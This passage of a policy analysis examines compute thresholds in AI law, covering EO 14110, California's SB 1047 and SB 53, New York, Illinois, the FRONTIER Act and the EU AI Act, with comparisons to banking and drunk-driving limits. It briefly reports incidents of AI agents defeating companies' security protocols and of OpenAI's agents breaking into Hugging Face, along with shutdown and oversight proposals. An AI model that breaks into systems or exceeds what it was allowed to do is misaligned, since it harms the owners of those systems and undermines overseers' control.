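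Another limit of voluntary access is that it reaches only the companies that agree, and only when they agree. Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US institute in August 2024, and the next three companies joined almost two years later. Developers also have a say in the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders usually get confidential information through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they know the problem at first hand and would also gain from a larger market for audits. METR's later experience at Anthropic, which removed most of the key evidence from the published report, fits the paper's description.

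Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, by how little the auditor has to take on trust. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. A law could therefore compel a company to admit auditors today, but they could not yet give the strongest kind of assurance about it. This supports the case for the voluntary institutes, which can develop the methods in the meantime.

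Voluntary arrangements also depend heavily on who is in office. The US institute's first director left soon after Trump's inauguration, and a later one was reportedly pushed out after four days. Commerce announced the May 2026 agreements on its website and then removed the page, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, although nothing suggests that the agreements ended. But a legal duty that rested on an executive order was no more durable, since the institute outlived the order's threshold. A statute would provide that durability, but Congress has not passed one for the institute or the threshold.

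It is also unclear how voluntary the access was. The three companies that signed in May 2026 did so while the White House was considering compulsory government review before release. The order it issued in June made the process voluntary. Companies may cooperate more readily when they expect a law if they don't, so the prospect of duties that never came into force may have helped the institutes get access. Nobody can measure that influence from outside, but it is a reason not to assume that the same cooperation would continue if legislatures credibly promised to wait.

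### Whether the threshold or the duty did the work

Most of the benefits in this record come from the duties placed on companies. The EU's AI Office grew because the Act gave it something to enforce by a certain date, and OpenAI's notification came from a duty to report serious incidents. The 10^25 threshold only helped determine which companies had those duties. If the EU had instead covered every company with large revenue from general-purpose models, it would have needed much the same office and received much the same notification. Even the Carnegie report treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the design decisions California still has to make.

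A reporting duty still needs a rule for whom it covers, and convenience was a good argument for using compute in 2023. But a law that set a compute threshold without a reporting duty would produce no knowledge.

Unlike a list of companies, a compute threshold could automatically cover a newcomer when it begins a large enough training run. Officials would then hear from a developer they had not thought to approach, and one that might have refused to sign a voluntary agreement. There is no public example of this yet. The companies known to have reported, published frameworks or opened their models to government testers are ones any official could have named in 2023.

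## Whether early thresholds lock in bad proxies

A threshold that brings useful duties can still do harm later if it becomes locked in, meaning that it stays in use after better measures exist because changing it is difficult or nobody acts. Supporters of early rules worry about this too. Ziosi expects California's initial choices, such as which companies to cover, to shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

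An early threshold can become locked in long before anyone tries to change it. Other lawmakers may copy it, so a correction would have to pass several legislatures instead of one. Developers may arrange their training to stay just below it. Once the law exists, officials and voters may also believe the problem has been dealt with and stop looking for anything better.

Under the strict definition of lock-in, AI laws can't yet have locked in compute as a measure, because no validated replacement exists. They can still lock in a particular compute threshold and the rules for what counts toward it.

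### How 10^26 spread

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023 without giving a reason. No model on the market had reached it, according to Maldonado's commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The drafters seem to have placed the threshold somewhat above the largest existing models. That is a sensible way to pick out the next generation of models, but it has little to do with how dangerous they will be. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for either this threshold or the European one.

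The order's 10^26 threshold was a stopgap, and officials had an explicit invitation to replace it. More than ten months later, in September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the number, though it tripled the network speed used to define a large computing cluster.

California's SB 1047 came closest to giving a new reason. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost test explained which developers the bill would spare, but not why 10^26 operations were dangerous. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security that the cost of such a training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. If the cost fell at a steady percentage rate, it would drop below $100 million after about 16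 months. A developer could then exceed 10^26 operations without being covered by the bill, because the training run would cost too little. By Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of $70 million, this was already possible in 2024.

SB 53 kept the number and dropped the price. The text in AGORA opens with sixteen legislative findings, and none of them explains 10^26.

New York gave up a partial fix for a weakness in the compute proxy when it adopted California's definition. The RAISE Act originally had its own $100 million cost test and also covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model. Maldonado reports that the amendments of March 2026 removed both in favor of California's language. Removing the cost test widened the law, since a training run above 10^26 operations now counts even if it costs less than $100 million. But the law also lost its provision for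 distilled models, and distillation is one of the known ways to get a capable model without much training compute. Illinois then adopted California's definition too.

The number has since returned to Washington in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations in nearly the same words as California's SB 53. Its sponsors did change other parts of the California law. They replaced its revenue test with joint tests of revenue and AI spending over three years: $50 million and $1 billion for a large developer, and $5 billion and $10 billion for a very large one. They also removed the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury before a developer has to report it. But they kept the compute figure, and Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives no reason for it.

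Other figures from Biden's order have spread too. A bill in the U.S. Congress defines a "covered data center" by a maximum capacity of 10^20 operations. The order used the same number, in operations per second, for large computing clusters.

States have decent reasons to copy each other's definitions. A company that offers one model in every state would rather count its operations once, under one set of rules, and a shared definition lets officials in different states compare what they receive. Maldonado worries that definitions will drift apart and make the law harder to follow. A mediocre threshold that states agree on may be more useful than three slightly better ones that conflict, at least while the main duty is to publish documents.

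That case weakens if the shared number becomes harder to correct, and the FRONTIER Act would make it harder. The Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. OpenAI had proposed something similar in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's plan as writing the state laws into federal law and then preempting the states.

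Even without preemption, the copying could become circular. SB 53 requires the officials who review its definitions to align them with any federal definition, as far as this fits the law's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, California's reviewers would have to defer to a number that no one had been required to justify. Congress would have taken it from California, which took it from a revoked executive order.

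This has not happened. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September, Saxena found that no AI bill that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Whether developers train below the line

There is no public evidence that any developer has held a model below a compute threshold to avoid a legal duty. The closest to a suspicious case is Claude 3.7, which *Boiler Wrecks* puts at just under 10^26 operations and a few tens of millions of dollars. But Anthropic released it in February 2025, five weeks after President Trump revoked the federal order and ten months before SB 53 took effect, so staying below the threshold would have gained the company very little. Kaplan also said later that outsiders had usually overestimated the compute behind Claude models, which makes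 "just under" doubtful.

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations is more interesting, because SB 53 did apply to those models. It still isn't good evidence that the company was avoiding the threshold, because Kaplan's explanation, that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, is sufficient. Using less compute also makes a model cheaper to train, which is reason enough for any company to do it.

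Efficiency gains make it hard to detect when a developer is avoiding a threshold. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer that needs 2 × 10^26 operations for some level of capability today could reach the same level with 10^26 in less than five months. It could stay under the threshold by waiting, and outsiders couldn't distinguish this from an ordinary effort to save compute. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game, but that is true only while a developer's methods stay the same, and those methods change quickly.

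Researchers who study avoidance in other fields look for bunching, an unusual number of cases just under a line. If developers were avoiding the 10^26 threshold, there would be many models at 9 × 10^25 and few at 1.1 × 10^26. This test needs accurate compute figures for many models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the American and European rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. The lack of evidence of avoidance is therefore only weak reassurance that it isn't happening.

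The incentive to stay below a threshold is probably also weak so far. The American laws mostly require large developers to write documents that most of them were already writing, so it would make little sense for a company to weaken a flagship model just to avoid a transparency report. The incentive would grow if the duties did, for example if crossing the threshold triggered compulsory testing throughout training.

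### Whether a law makes the problem look handled

California is the best place to look for complacency because its law has been in force the longest of the three state laws. There is some sign of it in how officials describe the law. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed in September, credits SB 53 with having "established baseline requirements" for deploying safe, secure and trustworthy AI. That gives the law too much credit, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) told legislators before they passed the bill that it prescribed no particular standards for what companies disclose. Anyone who relied on the governor's description would think the state had set standards that the legislature had left to the companies.

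Newsom's next step counts against the complacency argument. The same order started the review that produced the November recommendations, including one that the state set baseline standards. The order mentions apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI and agents that defeated companies' security protocols. Having a weak law did not stop the state from recognizing the law's weakness in less than a year, though it took some alarming incidents.

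Without those incidents, the law might have looked adequate for much longer. Complacency is also hard to observe, because it mainly results in nobody drafting a new bill.

### Who can change the number

A copied compute threshold does less damage if someone can correct it quickly. The table shows who could change it or related definitions under each instrument.

| Instrument | Who could make the change | What happened by December 2026 |
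|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | The Secretary of Commerce | The department proposed keeping 10^26; President Trump revoked the order |
| SB 1047 | A state agency, from 2027 | Governor Newsom vetoed the bill |
| SB 53, earlier draft | The attorney general, by regulation | Legislators removed the power |
| SB 53, as enacted | Only the legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
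| FRONTIER Act | An under secretary of commerce, but only upward | Not passed |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, in either direction | No change as of 27 July 2026 |

In the United States, the compute threshold has proved more durable than the powers to change it. According to the California Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer to keep up with the technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this power and the exclusion of all models below the compute threshold among the amendments that legislators made to satisfy opponents. Legislators made both changes to get the bill passed, not because of new evidence about which models are dangerous.

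California relies instead on a yearly review by its Department of Technology. Under the State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department reports to the legislature, which can ignore the report. The first report is due within weeks, but none appears yet on the State of California's web page for them, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

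The review also has a narrow purpose. The department has to keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", whether or not they are dangerous. It could reasonably advise raising the threshold as the largest models grow, and that would fulfil the review's purpose even if it left a smaller model that could help design a pathogen further below the threshold for coverage.

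The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to set the threshold where it will cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware, but it only lets the under secretary increase the threshold. This is a defect because better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The review that must take place at least every two years also considers only whether an increase is warranted. If evidence showed that models at 3 × 10^25 operations were dangerous, the under secretary would need a new act of Congress to cover them.

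Europe has the strongest power to revise its threshold. The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The figure also matters less in Europe, because crossing it creates only a presumption. But the Commission had not used its power to amend the figure by late July 2026, two years after the Act entered into force.

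Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Commission may be hesitating because a growing workload is a reason to raise the threshold and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. That would be a better explanation than inertia, but developers are subject to the old number either way.

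In November 2026, the Governor of California proposed baseline standards, independent testing, a shutdown power and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. None of these proposals is law. The only enacted changes in the announcement are SB 813, on verification organizations, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. None of the four main proposals would redefine a frontier model, though standards for "all AI developers" might apply to companies that have never trained a model using anywhere near the state's threshold of 10^26 operations. If the legislature adopts the proposals, California will have bypassed that threshold without revising it.

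### Bank size and blood alcohol

AI thresholds are too new to show whether lawmakers eventually fix a bad number, so the evidence here comes from two older American thresholds, whose histories differ a good deal.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted stricter rules for banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 applied them to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Like training compute, asset size was easy to count and only loosely related to the danger. A $60 billion bank that took deposits and made ordinary loans had to meet many of the same kinds of requirements as a global trading bank. In 2014, Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor responsible for regulation, suggested that $100 billion might be a better threshold. The law let regulators raise the threshold for only some of the rules, and Congress did not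 change the law until May 2018, when it raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion.

The correction therefore took almost eight years, and about half of that time passed after a senior regulator had publicly proposed it. It narrowed the law, largely under pressure from banks that wanted relief, although many regulators agreed with them. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $209 billion in assets, within the size range for which the 2018 law had loosened the rules. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser standards. The bank also had bad managers and slow supervisors, so the old threshold might not have saved it, but its failure is a reason not to assume that a revised threshold is a better one.

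Outsiders can also measure how banks avoid regulatory thresholds. New York Community Bancorp spent years keeping its average assets just below $50 billion. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson found in a 2018 study that banks just under Dodd-Frank's size thresholds slowed their growth. Banks had a reason to stay below those thresholds because crossing them brought expensive duties, which has mostly not been true of AI thresholds.

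The comparison with AI fails because AI changes much faster than banking. Bank assets grow by a few percent in a typical year, so a threshold that was roughly right in 2010 was only somewhat wrong by 2018. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year for eight years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.7 million. That rate is unlikely to hold for so long, but an eight-year delay would clearly be far worse for a compute threshold than for a bank threshold. Size is also part of what makes a bank dangerous, since a bigger failure spreads bigger losses, whereas training compute does no damage itself.

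Drunk-driving limits moved the other way. In 1938 expert committees recommended treating a driver as drunk at a blood-alcohol level of 0.15 percent, and Indiana adopted that limit in law the next year. It caught only people who were very drunk, and other states copied it. The experts lowered their recommendation to 0.10 percent in 1960. A study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, published in 1964, compared thousands of drivers in crashes with drivers who had passed the same places safely, and found that crash risk rose at levels well below 0.15 percent. Utah and Oregon lowered their limits to 0.08 percent in 1983.

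Fewer than half the states had followed by October 2000, when Congress decided to withhold some highway money from those that refused. By 2004 every state had adopted a limit of 0.08. The move from 0.15 to 0.08 had taken 65 years, the last four of them under federal pressure. Campaigners such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980, supplied much of the political will. Utah has since lowered its limit to 0.05.

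Here a crude early limit did not prevent a stricter one. Copying helped the lenient limit spread, but a federal rule later spread the stricter one much faster. A supporter of early AI thresholds could fairly cite this history if they also mention that the lenient limit lasted for decades and that drivers died during that time.

But alcohol regulators had an easier problem than AI regulators do. Alcohol affects drivers today much as it did in 1939, so blood alcohol remained a valid measure while legislators argued over the legal limit. There were also enough crashes for researchers to link blood alcohol levels to harm, as the Grand Rapids study did. AI regulators have a proxy whose meaning changes every year, and they hope there will never be enough catastrophes for a similar study.

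In both histories, lawmakers changed the threshold far more readily than they replaced the measure. Blood alcohol is still the standard, and regulators still sort banks first by asset size, although the Federal Reserve added other indicators in 2019, such as a bank's reliance on short-term funding. If AI follows this pattern, legislatures will still be debating whether the threshold should be 10^26 or 10^27 long after they should have switched to a different measure.

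### Thresholds that companies can rewrite

Capability thresholds in developers' own policies are too easy to change. A company can quickly correct a bad one, but it can just as easily remove a good one that has become inconvenient.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. There is a reasonable argument for doing so, since a company that pauses alone may only give the lead to a less careful rival. But that was equally true when Anthropic made the commitments, and they mattered most when keeping them would put the company at a disadvantage.

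The company's August risk report then reworded its thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) found the new wording on automated research harder to parse but acceptable. The threshold for novel biological weapons had narrowed to whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts, leaving out other ways a model might help. Mowshowitz considered substitution a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring the others.

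Mowshowitz now expects any leading developer to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold, even when it is technically below. If so, the written threshold matters less than the company's judgment at the time, which is a problem because the threshold was written in advance to restrain that judgment. Mowshowitz wants a much higher bar for changing a threshold when a model is about to reach it, but he does not want thresholds that can never be loosened, since companies would then make them weak from the start.

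Anthropic's handling of its research-acceleration threshold shows that discretion can also favor caution. In August it reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's progress, although METR thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The policy allowed it to base this on either observations of current models or expectations and its overall rate of progress, and it used the latter, citing "what we expect from future models".

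If the rule had required a measured doubling, Anthropic would have had to wait for proof that METR's estimates were too imprecise to supply. Because the rule counted expectations, the company could act before the evidence was conclusive, which is the purpose of an early warning. But outsiders can't check an expectation. If Anthropic had expected slower progress and stayed silent, they could not have shown that it was wrong. Making the disclosure in a securities filing may have helped, because misleading investors there is illegal.

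State law does little to restrain companies from rewriting their thresholds. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This prevents undisclosed changes, but the deadline runs from the date of the change, so a company could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and publish its justification weeks later. The FRONTIER Act would keep the 30-day rule for the justification and add federal minimum requirements for frameworks, which the under secretary would have to review every year. The act and California's proposed baseline standards would together set minimums that companies' frameworks have to meet, but neither is in force yet.

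## Whether early thresholds waste political support and provoke backlash

Even a compute threshold that legislators could easily correct might be a mistake if it used up the political support needed for a better rule. This complaint has two versions, and the evidence for each is different.

Critics who say early thresholds waste political support may mean that advocates have limited political capital (the trust, attention and favors they can draw on to get a law passed) and use it on a poor measure. This is a loss only if political capital runs down with use and a better measure was available at the time, and neither is obvious. A campaign can also recruit allies and teach legislators the subject, so its organizers may end up with more political capital than they started with, even if they lose.

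Or they may mean that a poor measure causes backlash. On this view, a measure that burdens the wrong companies or is easy to ridicule leads opponents to organize, and they stay organized and block better rules later. This is true only if the opponents object to the measure itself. If they object to the duties, or to any regulation by a state, a validated measure would have provoked them just as much. The opponents also need enough power later to stop a rule that would otherwise have passed.

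California's SB 1047 is the best test of both claims because the legislature passed it, the governor vetoed it, and its opponents put their reasons in writing.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

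Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

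The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could be fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum fines would be $20 million and $60 million. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages. The duties in these rules were far heavier than those in any of the three state laws that followed.

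Earlier drafts depended less on compute. One also covered models with capabilities similar to those of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which would have included efficient models trained with less compute. Legislators dropped that clause and added the cost test. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought this change severely weakened the bill.

Another draft let a developer exempt a model by certifying before training that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee removed the exemption. By the time the bill passed, its definition no longer included either of the two provisions based on what a model could do rather than compute alone.

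### What the opponents objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected mainly to the duties the bill placed on developers. It said they were vague, possibly infeasible and backed by harsh penalties, and that they would make developers liable for failing to foresee and block other people's harmful uses. It also objected that the bill regulated AI technology instead of high-risk applications. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) likewise said the bill's "fundamental problem" was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Even a perfectly accurate measure of a model's danger would not have answered that objection, because the bill would still have regulated models.

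OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the risks concerned national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. In the letter, OpenAI did not criticize the compute threshold, and it praised President Biden's executive order, which used the same 10^26 figure. Wiener replied that OpenAI did not criticize "a single provision" of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

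Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, came closest to arguing for waiting. They told the speaker of the state assembly that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped", and that there was no evidence to justify such a restrictive law. They were referring to the tests a developer would have to run after its model crossed the threshold. They also worried that developers of open models would leave California, and that the few large firms covered by the bill would gain influence over the regulator. But they would have supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and they welcomed the public reporting that recent amendments added.

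One badly chosen threshold did add to the opposition to SB 1047. Under the bill, a company that modified another developer's model took over responsibility for it only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the main compute threshold. The Assembly committee doubted that this made sense. According to leaked figures, which the committee did not fully trust, GPT-4 was originally trained on about 13 trillion word-pieces. OpenAI said that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples could start to change a model's behavior, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 word-pieces, or 65 million times fewer. Someone else could therefore make a safe model dangerous with very little computation, and the original developer would still be responsible for it. Developers who publish their models for anyone to modify had good reason to fear this.

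The final bill kept the fine-tuning figure and added a $10 million cost test. A better threshold would have made the liability rules easier to defend, but most of the objections would have remained.

Opponents also predicted great economic damage. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account based on anonymous supporters of the bill, uses share prices to test whether investors agreed. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law. If investors expected it to cost AI companies 6 percent of their value, share prices should already have fallen by about 2 percent and recovered that much after the veto. After the veto, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by an average of 0.5 percent, about the same as the Nasdaq index. This is decent evidence that investors did not expect the bill to hurt large companies, but it is weak evidence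 about startups, which have no public share price.

### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, xAI supported it, and Anthropic supported it after amendments. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 seem to support the backlash claim. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to basing regulation on "the cost and number of computations" needed to develop a model. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used it in a risky setting.

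Newsom agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties. But he wanted them to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Astral Codex Ten doubted that Newsom meant what he said about small models, and claimed that nobody wanted to reject the bill for regulating too few of them. That claim is too strong, because researchers such as Hooker had already warned that compute thresholds would miss dangerous small models. It describes the lobbying more accurately, since opponents mostly feared that the bill would reach small developers.

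Better evidence comes from SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It kept the compute threshold and applied most of its duties only to companies with large revenues, so it focused on the largest developers even more than SB 1047 had. If that focus had been the main obstacle, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. But SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirements that developers build in a shutdown capability, hire auditors and keep an unreasonably risky model off the market.

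The threshold was probably not the main reason for the veto, but it gave Newsom a respectable argument for it. A poor measure makes a bill easier to reject, because a governor who opposes the bill for other reasons can point to the measure's faults, and the bill's defenders have to admit that those faults exist.

There is little sign that voters shared the opposition. Astral Codex Ten reports that after opponents published a poll with loaded wording, people from both sides agreed on fairer wording for a second one. In that poll, Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent, with strong support from both Democrats and Republicans, so a poor measure had not turned the public against regulating AI. But most people had probably thought little about the bill before the poll, so their support may have been too weak to put pressure on a governor.

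### What the defeat cost

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The resulting working group published its final report in June 2025. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53, until then a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, would also require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents.

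These were close to the parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren and Eshoo had said they liked. After the veto, Dean Ball had suggested that the bill's supporters break it into smaller pieces, such as transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. Astral Codex Ten was skeptical, because supporters had already weakened SB 1047 a great deal and the large companies had fought it anyway. Ball's advice turned out to be good, as SB 53 passed and New York and Illinois adopted laws built on the same definition.

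Opposition continued after the bill became modest, however. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying also weakened SB 53. The table compares the two bills with the executive order Newsom signed in September 2026. The description of the order comes from *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Newsom's order, September 2026 |
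|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down the models they control | Not required | Agencies must develop recommendations on kill switches |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Not required | Agencies must develop recommendations on mandatory verification and embedded auditors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Agencies must develop recommendations on expanded reporting |

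LAist describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom had vetoed, so support for these ideas survived the veto. The failed bill may even have helped, since officials who suddenly wanted a shutdown rule in 2026 had one that the legislature had already debated and passed. But the incidents of that summer did the most to change Newsom's position, so this is weak evidence that the campaign for SB 1047 helped bring about the order.

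The clearest effect of SB 1047's defeat was delay. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years, and the audit dates support that estimate. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, while Illinois will require them from 2028. California doesn't require them yet. According to Moses, the two auditing laws the state passed in 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for verifiers and a registry of auditors that starts in 2029, but neither law requires developers to hire one. New California laws usually take effect the following January, so an audit requirement passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028.

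The lost time may have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 1047 defined a reportable incident more broadly than SB 53 does. Its definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls, even if no one was hurt, and it had no exception for evaluations. Wiener's claim that the bill would have covered the break-in is therefore plausible. But the developer would still have had to conclude that the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, which a company could have disputed.

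These costs came from losing, and a better measure probably would not have prevented the loss. If advocates wasted influence in 2024, they more likely did so by asking for audits, a shutdown capability and broad liability all at once than by basing the threshold on a count of operations. A transparency bill with the same threshold might have passed a year earlier than SB 53 did. But SB 53 may have looked moderate to Newsom partly because he had already seen SB 1047.

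Some opponents have changed their views less than the governor. Lofgren praised the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), saying that rules for AI risk should rest on empirical data and that the issue belonged at the federal level. She and Ro Khanna, another member of Congress who had opposed the bill, told Mission Local after the break-in that they did not regret their opposition. But Khanna does not oppose AI regulation in general. He now wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which would be more intrusive than anything in SB 53.

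### Whether advocates should have written standards

Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's mission alignment team, made a version of the limited-influence argument in June 2026, in an exchange with AI researchers Adrien Ecoffet and Yo Shavit. He faulted safety advocates for fighting over training FLOPs when they could have written usable technical standards.

SB 1047 gives this complaint some support. The bill required each developer to write its own tests and to consider guidance from federal institutes and other "reputable standard-setting organizations", but much of that guidance did not exist yet. Lofgren and Eshoo made the missing standards one of their main objections, and advocates could have answered them better if good standards had been ready. After the veto, companies could also have adopted a finished standard voluntarily, and another state could have written it into law.

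It is less clear that the fight over FLOPs kept advocates from this work. The sponsors of SB 1047 did not have to invent a threshold, because Biden's order already included one. Most of the opposition concerned liability, shutdowns and testing. The bill's three sponsors also differed in their ability to do this work. Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, could lobby a legislature but was unlikely to design a test for biological weapons risk. Achiam's criticism applies better to another sponsor, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, because the Center employs researchers.

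Standards are also slow to write. The European standards bodies missed their deadline, so advocates who started in 2024 could easily have had nothing ready by the time of the break-in. Achiam is right that somebody should have been writing standards, but the threshold does not seem to have stopped anyone from doing so.

### David Sacks and the 10^25 line

The clearest objection to a threshold itself came in October 2026 from David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, after a federal bill drafted by Anthropic began circulating in Congress. The bill would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

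Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal safety legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks said the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷ operations. He argued that large companies could more easily afford to comply than small ones, so the rule might protect Anthropic from competition.

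Sacks is right that a startup could cross the threshold. If prices have halved since 2024, as Heim and Koessler's figures imply, 10^25 operations now cost about $3.5 million. Kumar and Manning's forecast also suggests that the threshold will cover many more developers by the end of 2028 than it does today, though "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration.

The only response from Amodei that EconoTimes reports is his general case for federal law, which rests on the dangers of biological attacks, widespread job losses and a loss of human control. That case doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10^25. Anthropic offered a better reason four days later, although it was not replying to Sacks. Kaplan's disclosure means that some models that had advanced the frontier in 2026 were less than ten times above the proposed threshold, not a hundred times, so a threshold of 10^26 would miss them.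 Sacks's concern about startups would remain, but a revenue test like California's could address most of it without raising the compute threshold.

Newsom had complained that a compute threshold covered too few models, and Sacks complained that one would cover too many. Moving the threshold to address one complaint makes the other worse, which makes compute thresholds easy to attack. But a validated measure might not have satisfied Sacks either. If it showed that a startup's model was dangerous, the startup would have to pay for safeguards, and he could make the same argument about fixed costs and large competitors.

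### Federal attempts to override state laws

If early thresholds had provoked a damaging backlash, it would most likely appear in the campaign for federal preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws. Congress considered the broadest version in 2025, when the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a provision to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to Wiener.

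No state had yet enacted a compute threshold for frontier models, so no such law could have provoked the proposal. SB 1047 may have contributed, since companies had seen from it how far a large state might go in regulating AI. But the proposal targeted state AI rules in general, including many unrelated to training compute.

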